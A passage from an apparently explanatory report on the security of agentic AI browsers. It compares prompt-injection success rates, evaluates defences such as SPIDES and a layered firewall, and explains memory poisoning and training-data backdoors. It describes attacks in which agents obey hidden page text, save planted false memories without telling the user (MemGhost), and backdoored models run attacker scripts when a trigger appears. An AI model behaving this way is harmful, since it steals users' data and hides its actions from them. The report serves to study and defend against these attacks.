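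Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every reported injection test when run without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. This matters for attacks such as BragJack, in which the malicious prompt appears to come from the user.

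Outside testing of OpenAI's models found much higher attack success rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) gave agents harmless requests and placed the attacks in web content or elsewhere in their environment. In the browser tests, attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 24.8% against the older GPT-5.2. Attacks on browser settings or the user's records succeeded 87.5% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 37.5% against GPT-5.2. Attempts to steal data succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 (20%) than against GPT-5.2 (40%). OpenAI has released newer models since, and DTap's attacks differ from Anthropic's, so these figures can't be used to rank the two companies.

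The closest thing to a direct comparison between models is a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, though it covers more than browsers. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison in a report on its own model, but the other two models' rates are eight to ten times higher, which is hard to dismiss.

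Developers also search for new attacks themselves. OpenAI trained a model to act as the attacker, according to Fox News. The model tries an injection in simulation, predicts how the target would reason and act, and revises the attack. It has insight into the target's internal decisions, which OpenAI hopes will help it find weaknesses before criminals do. This method should produce harder tests than a fixed list of attacks, so a low attack success rate would be stronger evidence that the target resists injection.

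### Repeated exposure

A small chance of failure per page can become large over many pages. Suppose each hostile page independently has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent. The agent gets past *n* pages with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 100 pages, this is about 63%. At the 3.70% measured for Opus 5 without safeguards, 19 hostile pages would be enough to make a successful attack more likely than not.

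Most pages are not hostile. If one page in a thousand were, an agent would have to visit about 100,000 pages to meet 100 hostile ones. But an attacker who knows the user's email address can send 100 hostile messages to an inbox the agent reads.

The formula also assumes independence, meaning that the result on one page doesn't change the odds on the next. Published results for repeated attempts provide a check on this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Opus 4.5 figures, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, which are for an agent using a graphical interface. The expected rates below apply the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

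| Model | One attempt | Further attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, most likely because scenarios differ. A model may be easy to mislead in some and almost impossible in others, and extra attempts at the hard ones rarely succeed. In an extreme case, a model might always be misled by 1% of planted texts and never by the rest. Someone who copied one text onto 100 pages would then have a 1% chance of success, however many pages the agent read. Real models fall between this case and fully independent attempts, because they can respond differently to the same text on different occasions.

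Independence can also fail in the other direction. An attacker who sees which attempts fail can improve the next one. Planted text can stay in the conversation or in the agent's memory and make a later page more persuasive. Because many people use the same model, failures can happen together, so a company with a thousand users could suffer many thefts at once after a long period with none.

The table also shows that safeguards gave Opus 4.6 little protection against a persistent attacker, reducing the injection rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards. A low injection rate therefore applies only to the model, setting and number of attempts tested, and a browser maker cannot assume it holds for others.

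### Trusting a well-trained model

A browser maker could decide to trust a model if its injection rate is low enough. This is the simplest approach for the user, because the agent can read any site and finish tasks without extra approvals. Websites don't have to change either. The case for this approach is stronger with Opus 5 than it was a year ago.

Tests cover only the attacks someone has thought of. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks repeatedly defeated defences that depend on probability, including training and filters. Anthropic's best browser result needed auto mode as well as training, and Chrome has a second model check the agent's actions. Lowering the attack success rate is still useful because it leaves fewer attacks for the rest of the browser to stop. It also helps against false information that breaks no rule.

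### The semi-trusted model

Lan and Kaul, who work at eBay, let the model plan but don't let its plan take effect unchecked. They place only the browser, the extension containing their checks and the operating system in the trusted computing base, the part of a system that has to work correctly for everything else to be secure. Their Cognitive Firewall has three layers:

1. The Sentinel runs in the browser and compares the page's code with what a person can see. It blocks text that is nearly transparent, has almost no size or sits outside the page.
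2. The Planner runs on a server. It is a larger language model that looks for signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, before it writes a plan.
3. The Guard returns to fixed rules in the browser. It allows requests only to approved sites, and only of a kind that fits the task. If the user asked for a summary, the agent cannot send or delete anything.

The researchers tested 1,000 samples, about a third of them harmless. With only the Sentinel model in place, 86.9% of the attacks got through. Adding the Planner, a second model, reduced this to 39.2%, and adding the Guard, which is ordinary code, reduced it to 0.88%, or six attacks.

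These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's because the baseline counts every unfiltered attack as a success, although a good model would have resisted some. The Planner was also a small model, Llama 3 8B, so a stronger one might catch more. The Sentinel was weaker than its purpose suggests. The samples included 240 visual attacks, and it blocked 89.

In a further test, the attackers knew how the defence worked. Two of their 300 attempts (0.67%) succeeded. Both used polite, businesslike wording that led the system to misclassify the task as one that permits changes. The Guard applied its rules correctly, but the earlier misclassification had selected the wrong ones. Lan and Kaul suggest asking the user when the intention is unclear.

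The Guard, like other lists of allowed sites, would not stop a false date in W3C's calendar. Its implementation also intercepts only two functions that scripts use to send requests. A browser can submit a form or load an image without them, so a finished product would have to cover those routes too. The firewall's strict rules wrongly blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks, and checks that needed the server could take almost a second.

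### SPIDES

Zverev and colleagues make a much harsher assumption, that the attacker chooses a model's output once the model has read anything untrusted. They use this assumption to ask what the surrounding software can guarantee when training fails completely, and don't claim that real models are this easy to control.

Their system, SPIDES, uses information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and enforces rules about where labelled data may go. The user keeps a list of websites whose operators they trust. Those operators give each part of a page an integrity label, which marks whether they vouch for the content, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

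In the paper's example, a shop's page contains a product name and price, a customer review with a planted command, and the last digits of the user's payment card. The model sees the name and price. In place of the review and the card it sees placeholders, such as "var_2", so it can refer to hidden text without reading it. If the task requires more, the model has two options:

- It can send the hidden text to a separate quarantined model that has no tools. The answer comes back as another placeholder.
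- It can ask to see the text. SPIDES then adds that text's labels to the whole context. After the agent has read the review, SPIDES treats everything the model produces as untrusted, and this status never improves during the task.

The browser's code applies the rules, and the model cannot change them. The agent may always read a page but may never run arbitrary code. It may click, navigate or submit a form on a trusted site only if its context and inputs contain no untrusted content, because the user may have an account there. On an untrusted site, or when filling in a form without submitting it, the agent may proceed if nothing untrusted has influenced the action or if the destination is authorised to receive all the data involved. SPIDES asks the user about any other action that breaks these rules.

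This approach doesn't depend on the same-origin policy. Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring that policy for agents is neither sufficient nor necessary. An attacker could make an agent post the user's private account details in a public comment on the same website without any data crossing an origin. Copying product details from several shops into the user's notes does cross origins, but it does no harm.

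To test this, the researchers built MicroNet, a set of 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. When planted instructions reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's actions. The table combines the paper's separate results for different types of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES | Attacks successful without a defence | Attacks successful with SPIDES |
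|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 0% |

The high rates without a defence result from the harsh assumption, so they are weak evidence of how easily these models can be manipulated. The zero rates confirm that the rules work as designed on this benchmark. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES because the provider's safety classifiers had been blocking responses to documents containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of those documents from the main model.

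SOPGuard, which checks only transfers between origins, let through 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks. UCM, an earlier system, hides untrusted text but lets a quarantined model return short answers, such as a number. It stopped every planted instruction but was still vulnerable to false data in 43.3% to 63.3% of cases, though the benchmark had only six such attacks. The researchers' extension of UCM, which kept those answers hidden, also blocked every attack, but its agents completed fewer tasks than SPIDES's on every model.

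SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard in its ordinary, less protective form. The tests assumed a user who always recognises harmful requests, but real people sometimes miss them. The additional model calls roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

SPIDES places its largest burden on website operators, who must label their pages and keep the labels accurate as the pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. MicroNet's labels were correct by construction, but labels on real sites would often be missing or wrong. Unlabelled content on a trusted site counts as trusted and public, so an operator who forgot to label customer reviews would leave the agent exposed. The confidentiality labels also name whole websites as readers, so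 they cannot always distinguish a message to the right colleague from one to the wrong colleague on the same service.

In the holiday task, SPIDES would hide the whole Catalan page if the user had not listed the site as trusted. The agent would probably have to reveal the dates to use them, and from then on it would need the user's approval to click "Save" in W3C's calendar. If the user had listed the site and its operator vouched for the holiday table, the agent could finish without asking. It would then also trust changes made by anyone able to edit that table. SPIDES also trusts the browser, the agent's software and the model's provider, so it does not protect against an intruder on the provider's servers.

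## What the infrastructure exposes

The infrastructure consists of the machines and software that store, serve and run the model and the browser. An intruder on the provider's servers can attack without planting anything on a web page. Google's infrastructure layer covers only the parts for the model, so a browser maker has to add the parts for the browser.

The developer's side of the infrastructure includes the stored weights, the servers that run the model, the systems that build the browser and, in some products, a browser in the cloud. The user's side is a computer with the browser installed and perhaps a local model. An intruder on the user's side usually reaches one person's data, but one on the developer's side may reach everyone who uses the product.

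### Stolen, altered and overloaded models

Google warns that attackers could steal, manipulate or poison the models and weights in storage. Theft does not immediately harm the holiday agent's user, but a thief with a copy of the model can test thousands of sentences on it without the developer seeing the failed attempts, and then plant the most effective one on the Catalan page.

Altered weights are more dangerous, because an intruder could make the model behave normally until it reads a certain phrase, then treat the text after it as the user's request. Testing before release would not reveal a later change to the weights, which Onofri lists as runtime model poisoning. An intruder who controls the framework code doesn't need to alter the weights, because that code carries out the model's calculations and handles every prompt.

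Google recommends conventional protections, such as securing the machines and network, controlling access, and checking the integrity of software dependencies. Its list of components gives no example of someone stealing or altering a browser's model, so the case for these threats is based on how the systems work.

AI services are also an attractive target for denial of service, because each request takes a lot of computation. A malicious page could keep an agent repeating the same steps, which would waste the vendor's computing power without the attacker sending the vendor any requests.

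There is little evidence from browsers. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier research in which comments planted on a website crashed a browser from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud. If the holiday agent crashed halfway through, it could leave some dates missing, and a restarted agent might enter others twice.

### Poisoned packages

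Two incidents in 2026 show how an attack on ordinary software can come close to an agentic browser. On 31 March, OpenAI's automated process for signing its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. According to The Hacker News (2026), attackers had hijacked the package maintainer's account and published two versions containing a backdoor. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

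OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the process had access to the certificate for signing several apps, including Atlas. A signing certificate lets macOS verify who made an app. Someone who stole it could distribute a fake Atlas under OpenAI's name and collect every password that people typed into it. Defences against prompt injection would not protect those users, because the attacker would control the browser's code.

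OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, partly because of when it ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway and stopped Apple's approval process from accepting new software signed with the old one. By default, macOS would then block a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI blamed its own configuration, which referred to outside code by a label that can move to a new version instead of by a fixed identifier. It also set no minimum waiting period for newly published packages.

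In May, malware in TanStack, another open-source library, reached two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company was already introducing waiting periods but had not yet applied them to these computers. The malware stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories that also contained signing certificates. OpenAI replaced its certificates again, so Mac users had to update Atlas again by 12 June, five weeks after the first deadline.

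In both cases, OpenAI hired outside investigators and found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or changed its software. These are OpenAI's own accounts, though the company is frank about its mistakes. They show that a compromised package can get within reach of a browser's signing keys, but not that anyone has used such a package to harm an agentic browser's users.

### Sessions and commands on the vendor's servers

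ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director run the browser on remote servers. If one of them did the holiday task, the session cookie for W3C's human-resources system would be on the vendor's servers. The password would pass through those servers too if the user typed it into the remote browser.

Ukani and colleagues built a website that stored data in each agent's browser and checked whether it remained in a new session. Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Project Mariner and Director all kept some of it by default, although ChatGPT Agent kept only cookies. Director neither told users that it kept data nor let them delete it. A login to W3C's system could therefore outlast the task, and an intruder on the server could use it without knowing the password. The study did not measure how well the vendors protected the stored data.

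A local browser keeps the cookies on the user's computer, but the vendor's servers may still control the browser. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* traced the messages between Comet and Perplexity. Perplexity's server sends commands such as "LEFT_CLICK" with screen coordinates, and a privileged extension carries them out. Atlas and Comet both accept commands from approved domains belonging to their respective vendors.

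Besides script flaws on those domains, Varonis lists taking over a subdomain and running code on the vendor's server as ways in. An attacker who got in could bypass the model and send clicks directly to the user's browser. In Edge, Copilot responded that it could not open a website, but a script the researchers ran in Copilot's page opened Google using the browser's internal tools. Brave Leo loads its panel from files inside the browser, so an attacker cannot use a script flaw on a remote website to take over the panel in the same way. Leo also had far less power to act when Varonis examined it.

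### Where the browser and the model run

The W3C discussion that Jones took part in focused on where the AI engine runs. Where the browser runs matters just as much, because it determines where the cookies are. Ukani and colleagues describe where the products in this table run, but the consequences are inferences.

| Arrangement | Cookies | Page text | Logs | What one compromised machine yields |
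|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local browser, remote model (Comet, Claude for Chrome) | User's computer | User's computer and, for whatever the agent reads, the model's servers | Browsing history on the computer; prompts and agent activity on the vendor's servers | User's computer: one person's sessions and files. Vendor's server: many users' prompts and page text, and possibly control of their browsers |
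| Local browser, local model (Browser Use with an on-device model) | User's computer | User's computer | User's computer, unless the software sends usage reports | One person's sessions, files and page text, along with a copy of the model |
| Remote browser, remote model (ChatGPT Agent, Project Mariner, Director) | Vendor's servers | Vendor's servers | Vendor's servers | Vendor's server: the sessions and page text of everyone whose browser runs there. User's computer: access to the agent's account, which may be enough to command the remote browser |

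Most products depend on the vendor's servers for the model. Of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues studied, only Browser Use could run with a model on the user's own device.

If a malicious page breaks out of a remote browser, the attacker reaches a rented machine without the user's files. By contrast, *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that local agents with their own clean browser typically run with direct access to the computer's file system. A remote browser that started empty and deleted its cookies after every task would leave little to steal, but vendors keep users logged in because users don't want to enter their passwords every time.

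A local model keeps page text away from the vendor but gives the browser more to protect. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome and many agentic browsers are built, accepts in its *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* that Chrome cannot hide a model's weights from the people whose computers it runs on. An attacker can therefore test attacks on a copy of the model without breaking into any system.

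Chromium also warns that the software that runs models is written in languages that do not prevent memory errors. A specially made image could exploit such an error to take over the process that runs the model, so Chromium requires a sandbox for models that process complex, untrusted data. Several features may share one model, and its behaviour could reveal something about earlier inputs, so the browser must keep the features' sessions separate. Chromium trusts a model as much as other Chrome code if the browser can verify where it came from, for example through Chrome's own updater.

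Changing where the model runs does not prevent prompt injection. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* compares a cloud service, Mozilla's Tabstack, with a program that runs entirely on a Mac. When asked to summarise a page, Tabstack instead followed instructions in invisible text and submitted the conversation to Brave's test server through a form. Mozilla had fixed the problem by 1 June 2026.

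Cotypist, a Mac program, suggests the next words as someone types. Text planted in a local document made it suggest "BANANA" in a sentence about London's weather, and Brave also got it to suggest the user's credentials. The damage was smaller than with Tabstack because Cotypist cannot act by itself and the user has to accept each suggestion. This difference comes from the programs' tools rather than from where their models run, since a local model with browser tools could have submitted the same form that Tabstack did.

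### Outdated Chromium builds

An agentic browser built on Chromium needs Chromium's security fixes as soon as possible. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind, which allows an attacker to combine prompt injection with a conventional browser exploit. In the holiday task, the attack could work like this:

1. Someone who can add text to the Catalan page, but not scripts, plants a line telling the agent to open another website.
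2. The agent opens it, and the site runs code that exploits a flaw already fixed in newer versions of Chromium.
3. If the code also escapes the browser's sandbox, the attacker can take the user's cookies directly.

The attacker needs the model only for the first step. After that, approval prompts and checks on the agent's clicks no longer help, because the attacker's code can bypass the part of the browser that enforces them. A limit on which sites the agent may open could still stop the attack at the beginning.

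Trail of Bits does not name the outdated browsers or say how many it found. Ukani and colleagues report that on 19 September 2025, Director was using Chromium 124, which was 16 major versions behind and had 340 publicly listed vulnerabilities. Browserbase dismissed their report in October, but Director had a current version by 13 November. Director was the only one of the eight agents they marked as outdated. They don't say how much delay counted as a problem, so they may have passed browsers that were only a few weeks behind.

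Short delays in adopting security fixes are becoming more serious. Google reports that language models now write candidate fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities and that recent releases contain far more security fixes than before, so a browser that skips one release misses more fixes. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

OpenAI's waiting periods protect against new packages that turn out to be malicious, but the same delay for Chromium would leave known flaws unpatched. It makes sense for browser makers to delay routine updates to small packages but install Chromium's security releases immediately.

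Even an up-to-date browser can lose protections when a company adapts it for an agent. Six of the eight agents gave no warning about a test page on Google's list of dangerous sites. The other two, Claude for Chrome and Claude Computer Use, showed a warning because they inherited it from the underlying browser. Director also opened websites with expired security certificates, which could let someone on the network impersonate those sites. Perplexity patched Comet's missing warnings by early December, while OpenAI dismissed the report about ChatGPT Agent. Some of the researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but they describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

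### Reading encrypted traffic

An attacker may learn something about the user without breaking into either end of the connection. AI services usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider, could use this pattern to guess the topic of a user's question.

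The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions out of training so the classifiers could not succeed just by memorising the wording.

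For 17 models, the researchers project that an observer could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one. However, the published percentages imply that the test contained only about 2,300 unrelated conversations per model. One false alarm among them would have reduced the projected share of flagged conversations that were really about money laundering from 100% to less than 5%. The researchers also advise caution about the projection. The experiment shows that the traffic reveals information, but not that an internet provider could reliably pick out one customer in 10,000.

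By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections against the attack, while some other providers had declined or not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece of an answer to disguise that piece's length. On one model, this reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. McDonald and Bar Or think this protection probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Sending several words together also helped with most models, but less with GPT-4o-mini.

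Whisper Leak is evidence about AI services in general. The researchers did not test browser agents, which send long page texts to the model and often receive short commands in return. The attack might work better or worse on that traffic.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied research agents, which are closer to agentic browsers. The agents visited 70 to 140 domains while researching questions online. An observer who saw only the IP addresses and timing of the visits could reconstruct prompts that captured over 73% of the original's purpose and subject knowledge. By watching several sessions, the observer could also infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits.

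The holiday task would reveal less because it involves only two websites, but visiting the Catalan government's site and then W3C's already suggests where an employee lives. Running the model locally would not hide these visits, since the browser still has to contact both sites. A remote browser would hide them from the user's internet provider, but the vendor could see them.

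## What the data layer exposes

The vendor of a remote browser can see which sites the agent visits, and it can also keep a record of them. Most people would call that record data, but it has no place in Google's data layer. In an agentic browser, the word can mean three things:

- Training data is the text and other material from which a developer trains the model.
- Stored data is what the product keeps between sessions, such as the agent's memory, chat logs and browsing history.
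- Page content is what the agent reads during a task.

Google's data layer covers only training data. Stored data falls outside it, and the risks from page content belong to the tool and model boundaries. Google's terminology is confusing here because it also uses "data poisoning" for attacks on documents that an agent looks up while it works.

### One hostile page at three times

Suppose someone adds a line to the Catalan page saying that every holiday entry should include a certain outside address as a guest. The agent reads the line today and saves it to memory tomorrow. Next year a crawler, a program that gathers web pages in bulk, collects the page for training.

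| Time | Kind of data | Who is at risk | What removes the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Page content | The user, during this task | Starting a new chat |
| Tomorrow | Stored data | The user, whenever the agent retrieves the entry | Deleting the entry from memory |
| Next year | Training data | Possibly everyone who uses the model | Filtering before training, or retraining afterwards |

If the Catalan government deletes the line next week, the crawler will never see it, but the agent's memory will still have a copy.

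The same text is unlikely to work at all three times. Prompt injection needs only one page, read at the right moment, whereas one page is a tiny part of a training set and would probably change nothing. How the text gets onto the page also matters. An agent's browser runs a page's scripts and can display its advertisements, so an advertisement can carry an injection. Many crawlers save the page before any scripts run, while the advertising space is still empty. A reader's comment is usually part of the page from the start, so it can reach both the agent and the training set.

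A browser maker can control what its agent reads and remembers. If it uses another company's model, it has to rely on that company to check the training data.

### Poisoned memory

An agent's memory is usually a set of notes that its software adds to the chat context, either at the start of each session or when they seem relevant. In ordinary prompt injection, the attacker has to get text into the context each time it is to do harm, but once an agent saves that text to memory, the software can add it again in later sessions. The saved note may also no longer show its source, which leaves the model less basis for treating it as untrusted than when it was text on a stranger's website.

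*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack much like the one on the Catalan page. The user gives the agent an outside source and asks a question about it. The source also contains an unrelated rule, which the agent may save. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account as an attendee, which leaks the event.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, published in July 2026, measures how often such attacks work when they arrive by email. It mainly tests OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software. The paper's attack program, MemGhost, writes an email meant to plant a false note. An attack counts as successful only if the agent saves the note, the agent's reply doesn't mention it, and the note influences a later session. In one test, the note claimed that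 the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000.

The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports results for 56 test cases. When the agents worked in the background, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against the Claude Code agent with Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate was generally lower when the user could see the reply. The researchers trained MemGhost on their own copy of a personal agent, rewarding emails that got the agent to save a note without mentioning it in the reply. Cruder emails, which simply told the agent to save something quietly, mostly failed.

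An agentic browser that summarises the user's Gmail and can write to a memory has the two abilities that MemGhost needs, although neither of the agents tested is a browser. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many such emails a spam filter would stop.

Forcepoint, a security company, demonstrated a version of this attack that starts with a web page, using a travel assistant with a separate browser tool. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that the tool downloaded the whole page and passed its text to the model, including text hidden from human visitors. The assistant saved the hidden text as a useful fact. When the user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the attacker's fake company.

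In October 2025, LayerX described an attack on ChatGPT's memory in which the agent doesn't have to read a malicious page at all. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) lists the steps:

1. The user logs in to ChatGPT and later opens a malicious link.
2. The page uses cross-site request forgery to send ChatGPT a request under the user's login. The request writes hidden instructions into memory.
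3. The user asks ChatGPT an ordinary question, which brings the instructions into the conversation. LayerX says this can lead to the attacker running code.

The attacker uses an ordinary web flaw to write instructions to memory, and the model then follows them. LayerX says the attack affects ChatGPT in any browser but is particularly dangerous in Atlas, where users are logged in by default. Retiring Atlas would therefore not fix it. LayerX reported the attack to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot easily check how serious it was.

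A planted memory can also stay inactive for a long time. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) studies entries that take effect only when the user discusses a sensitive subject, such as money. *MemVenom* (2026) studies web agents whose memories can include images as well as text. In its attack, a poisoned memory does nothing until the agent sees a particular trigger, and then it influences what the agent does on the page. A browser maker that tests its agent only right after the agent reads a hostile page could therefore miss the problem.

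Sources differ on how common these attacks are. David Kasabji of the technology company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that most examples still come from security researchers. However, AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft found more than 50 examples of what it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning" in links emailed over 60 days, and traced them to 31 real companies. Both accounts could be right if businesses have adopted the technique for marketing sooner than criminals have for theft.

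### Protecting an agent's memory

Forcepoint recommends treating every new memory as untrusted and giving it a risk score before the agent saves it. The software could then reject a risky entry, mark it as untrusted or ask the user about it. This should catch an instruction to ignore security rules. It is less likely to catch a false telephone number for a travel company, which looks just like a real one.

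Saving the source with each memory entry would help. Trail of Bits proposes keeping a list of the origins that have entered each chat, which includes loaded pages and attachments but not memories. If the agent saved the Catalan line yesterday and retrieved it in a new chat today, the list would be empty and the agent could contact any site. Storing the Catalan origin with the note, and adding it to the list on retrieval, would close this gap. SOPGuard and SPIDES, which track the source of text within a task, would also need to keep their labels with anything the agent remembers.

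The browser could also notify the user of every change to memory. The browser's own code should write the notice, because MemGhost trains its emails to keep the model from mentioning the change. A user may not see the notice in time if the agent works at night, but the browser could hold new entries until the user returns.

### Poisoned training data

Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes two ways to poison training data. In direct poisoning, someone alters the training set itself, as when an employee deliberately mislabels images. In indirect poisoning, the attacker alters a source, such as a public web page, before the developer collects it. People who rate a model's answers can also corrupt later training by giving bad answers high ratings.

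Attackers often want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because the model otherwise behaves normally. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

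Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

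The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not succeed with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens were poisoned. If the attack had needed 0.1%, as in some earlier experiments, it would have taken 260 million poisoned tokens instead of 420,000.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but very different from data theft. Anthropic says the result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in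 LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

### From gibberish to actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. This backdoor was more dangerous because it made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time, so one backdoor could serve many purposes.

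The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in the user's own request. The table shows how often at least one of 32 runs produced the malicious command after all post-training, so the rate for a single run is lower.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
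|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The most effective documents stated the rule as a fact, such as a programmer's note that a certain folder triggers the command as part of an installation. When the poisoned documents instead imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, the file-path attack on the largest model succeeded only 3.2% of the time. Poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger and did about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

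These results required far more poisoned data than Souly and colleagues used. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' attacker supplies about 500,000 documents, judging by their figures for smaller amounts. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues also tested command-line agents, not browsers, and their backdoor could only repeat a fixed command.

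A browser version might use a web address as the trigger. For example, a poisoned model could behave normally until the user opened W3C's human-resources system, then send the personnel record elsewhere. A filter would find no planted text on the page. Tracking where the text came from would not help either, because the whole chat context could come from trusted sources. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the agent's actions before they take effect. A fixed list of permitted sites would still block this transfer.

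### Getting poison into a training set

An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on someone else's website would get through. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and simulated the comments so as not to disrupt real sites. They multiplied three probabilities:

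- About 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- On those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion from a web page to plain text.
- About 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality.

The result is about 0.13% of all pages. To place 250 poisoned documents in the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random, or about 6,300 if they picked only pages with comments. By the same calculation, the 500,000 documents in the agent experiment would take over 12 million comments. These figures assume that every comment section accepts the attacker's post, but many sites require a login or have moderators.

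Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. The poison made up at most 0.1% of the training tokens. Before post-training, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without poison. After post-training, the difference was less than three percentage points. Larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones.

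Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Their backdoor grew stronger with model size and survived post-training. Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. A general preference for one company can affect many ordinary answers, and post-training changes those answers. A command tied to a specific trigger may never come up during post-training and so go uncorrected. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

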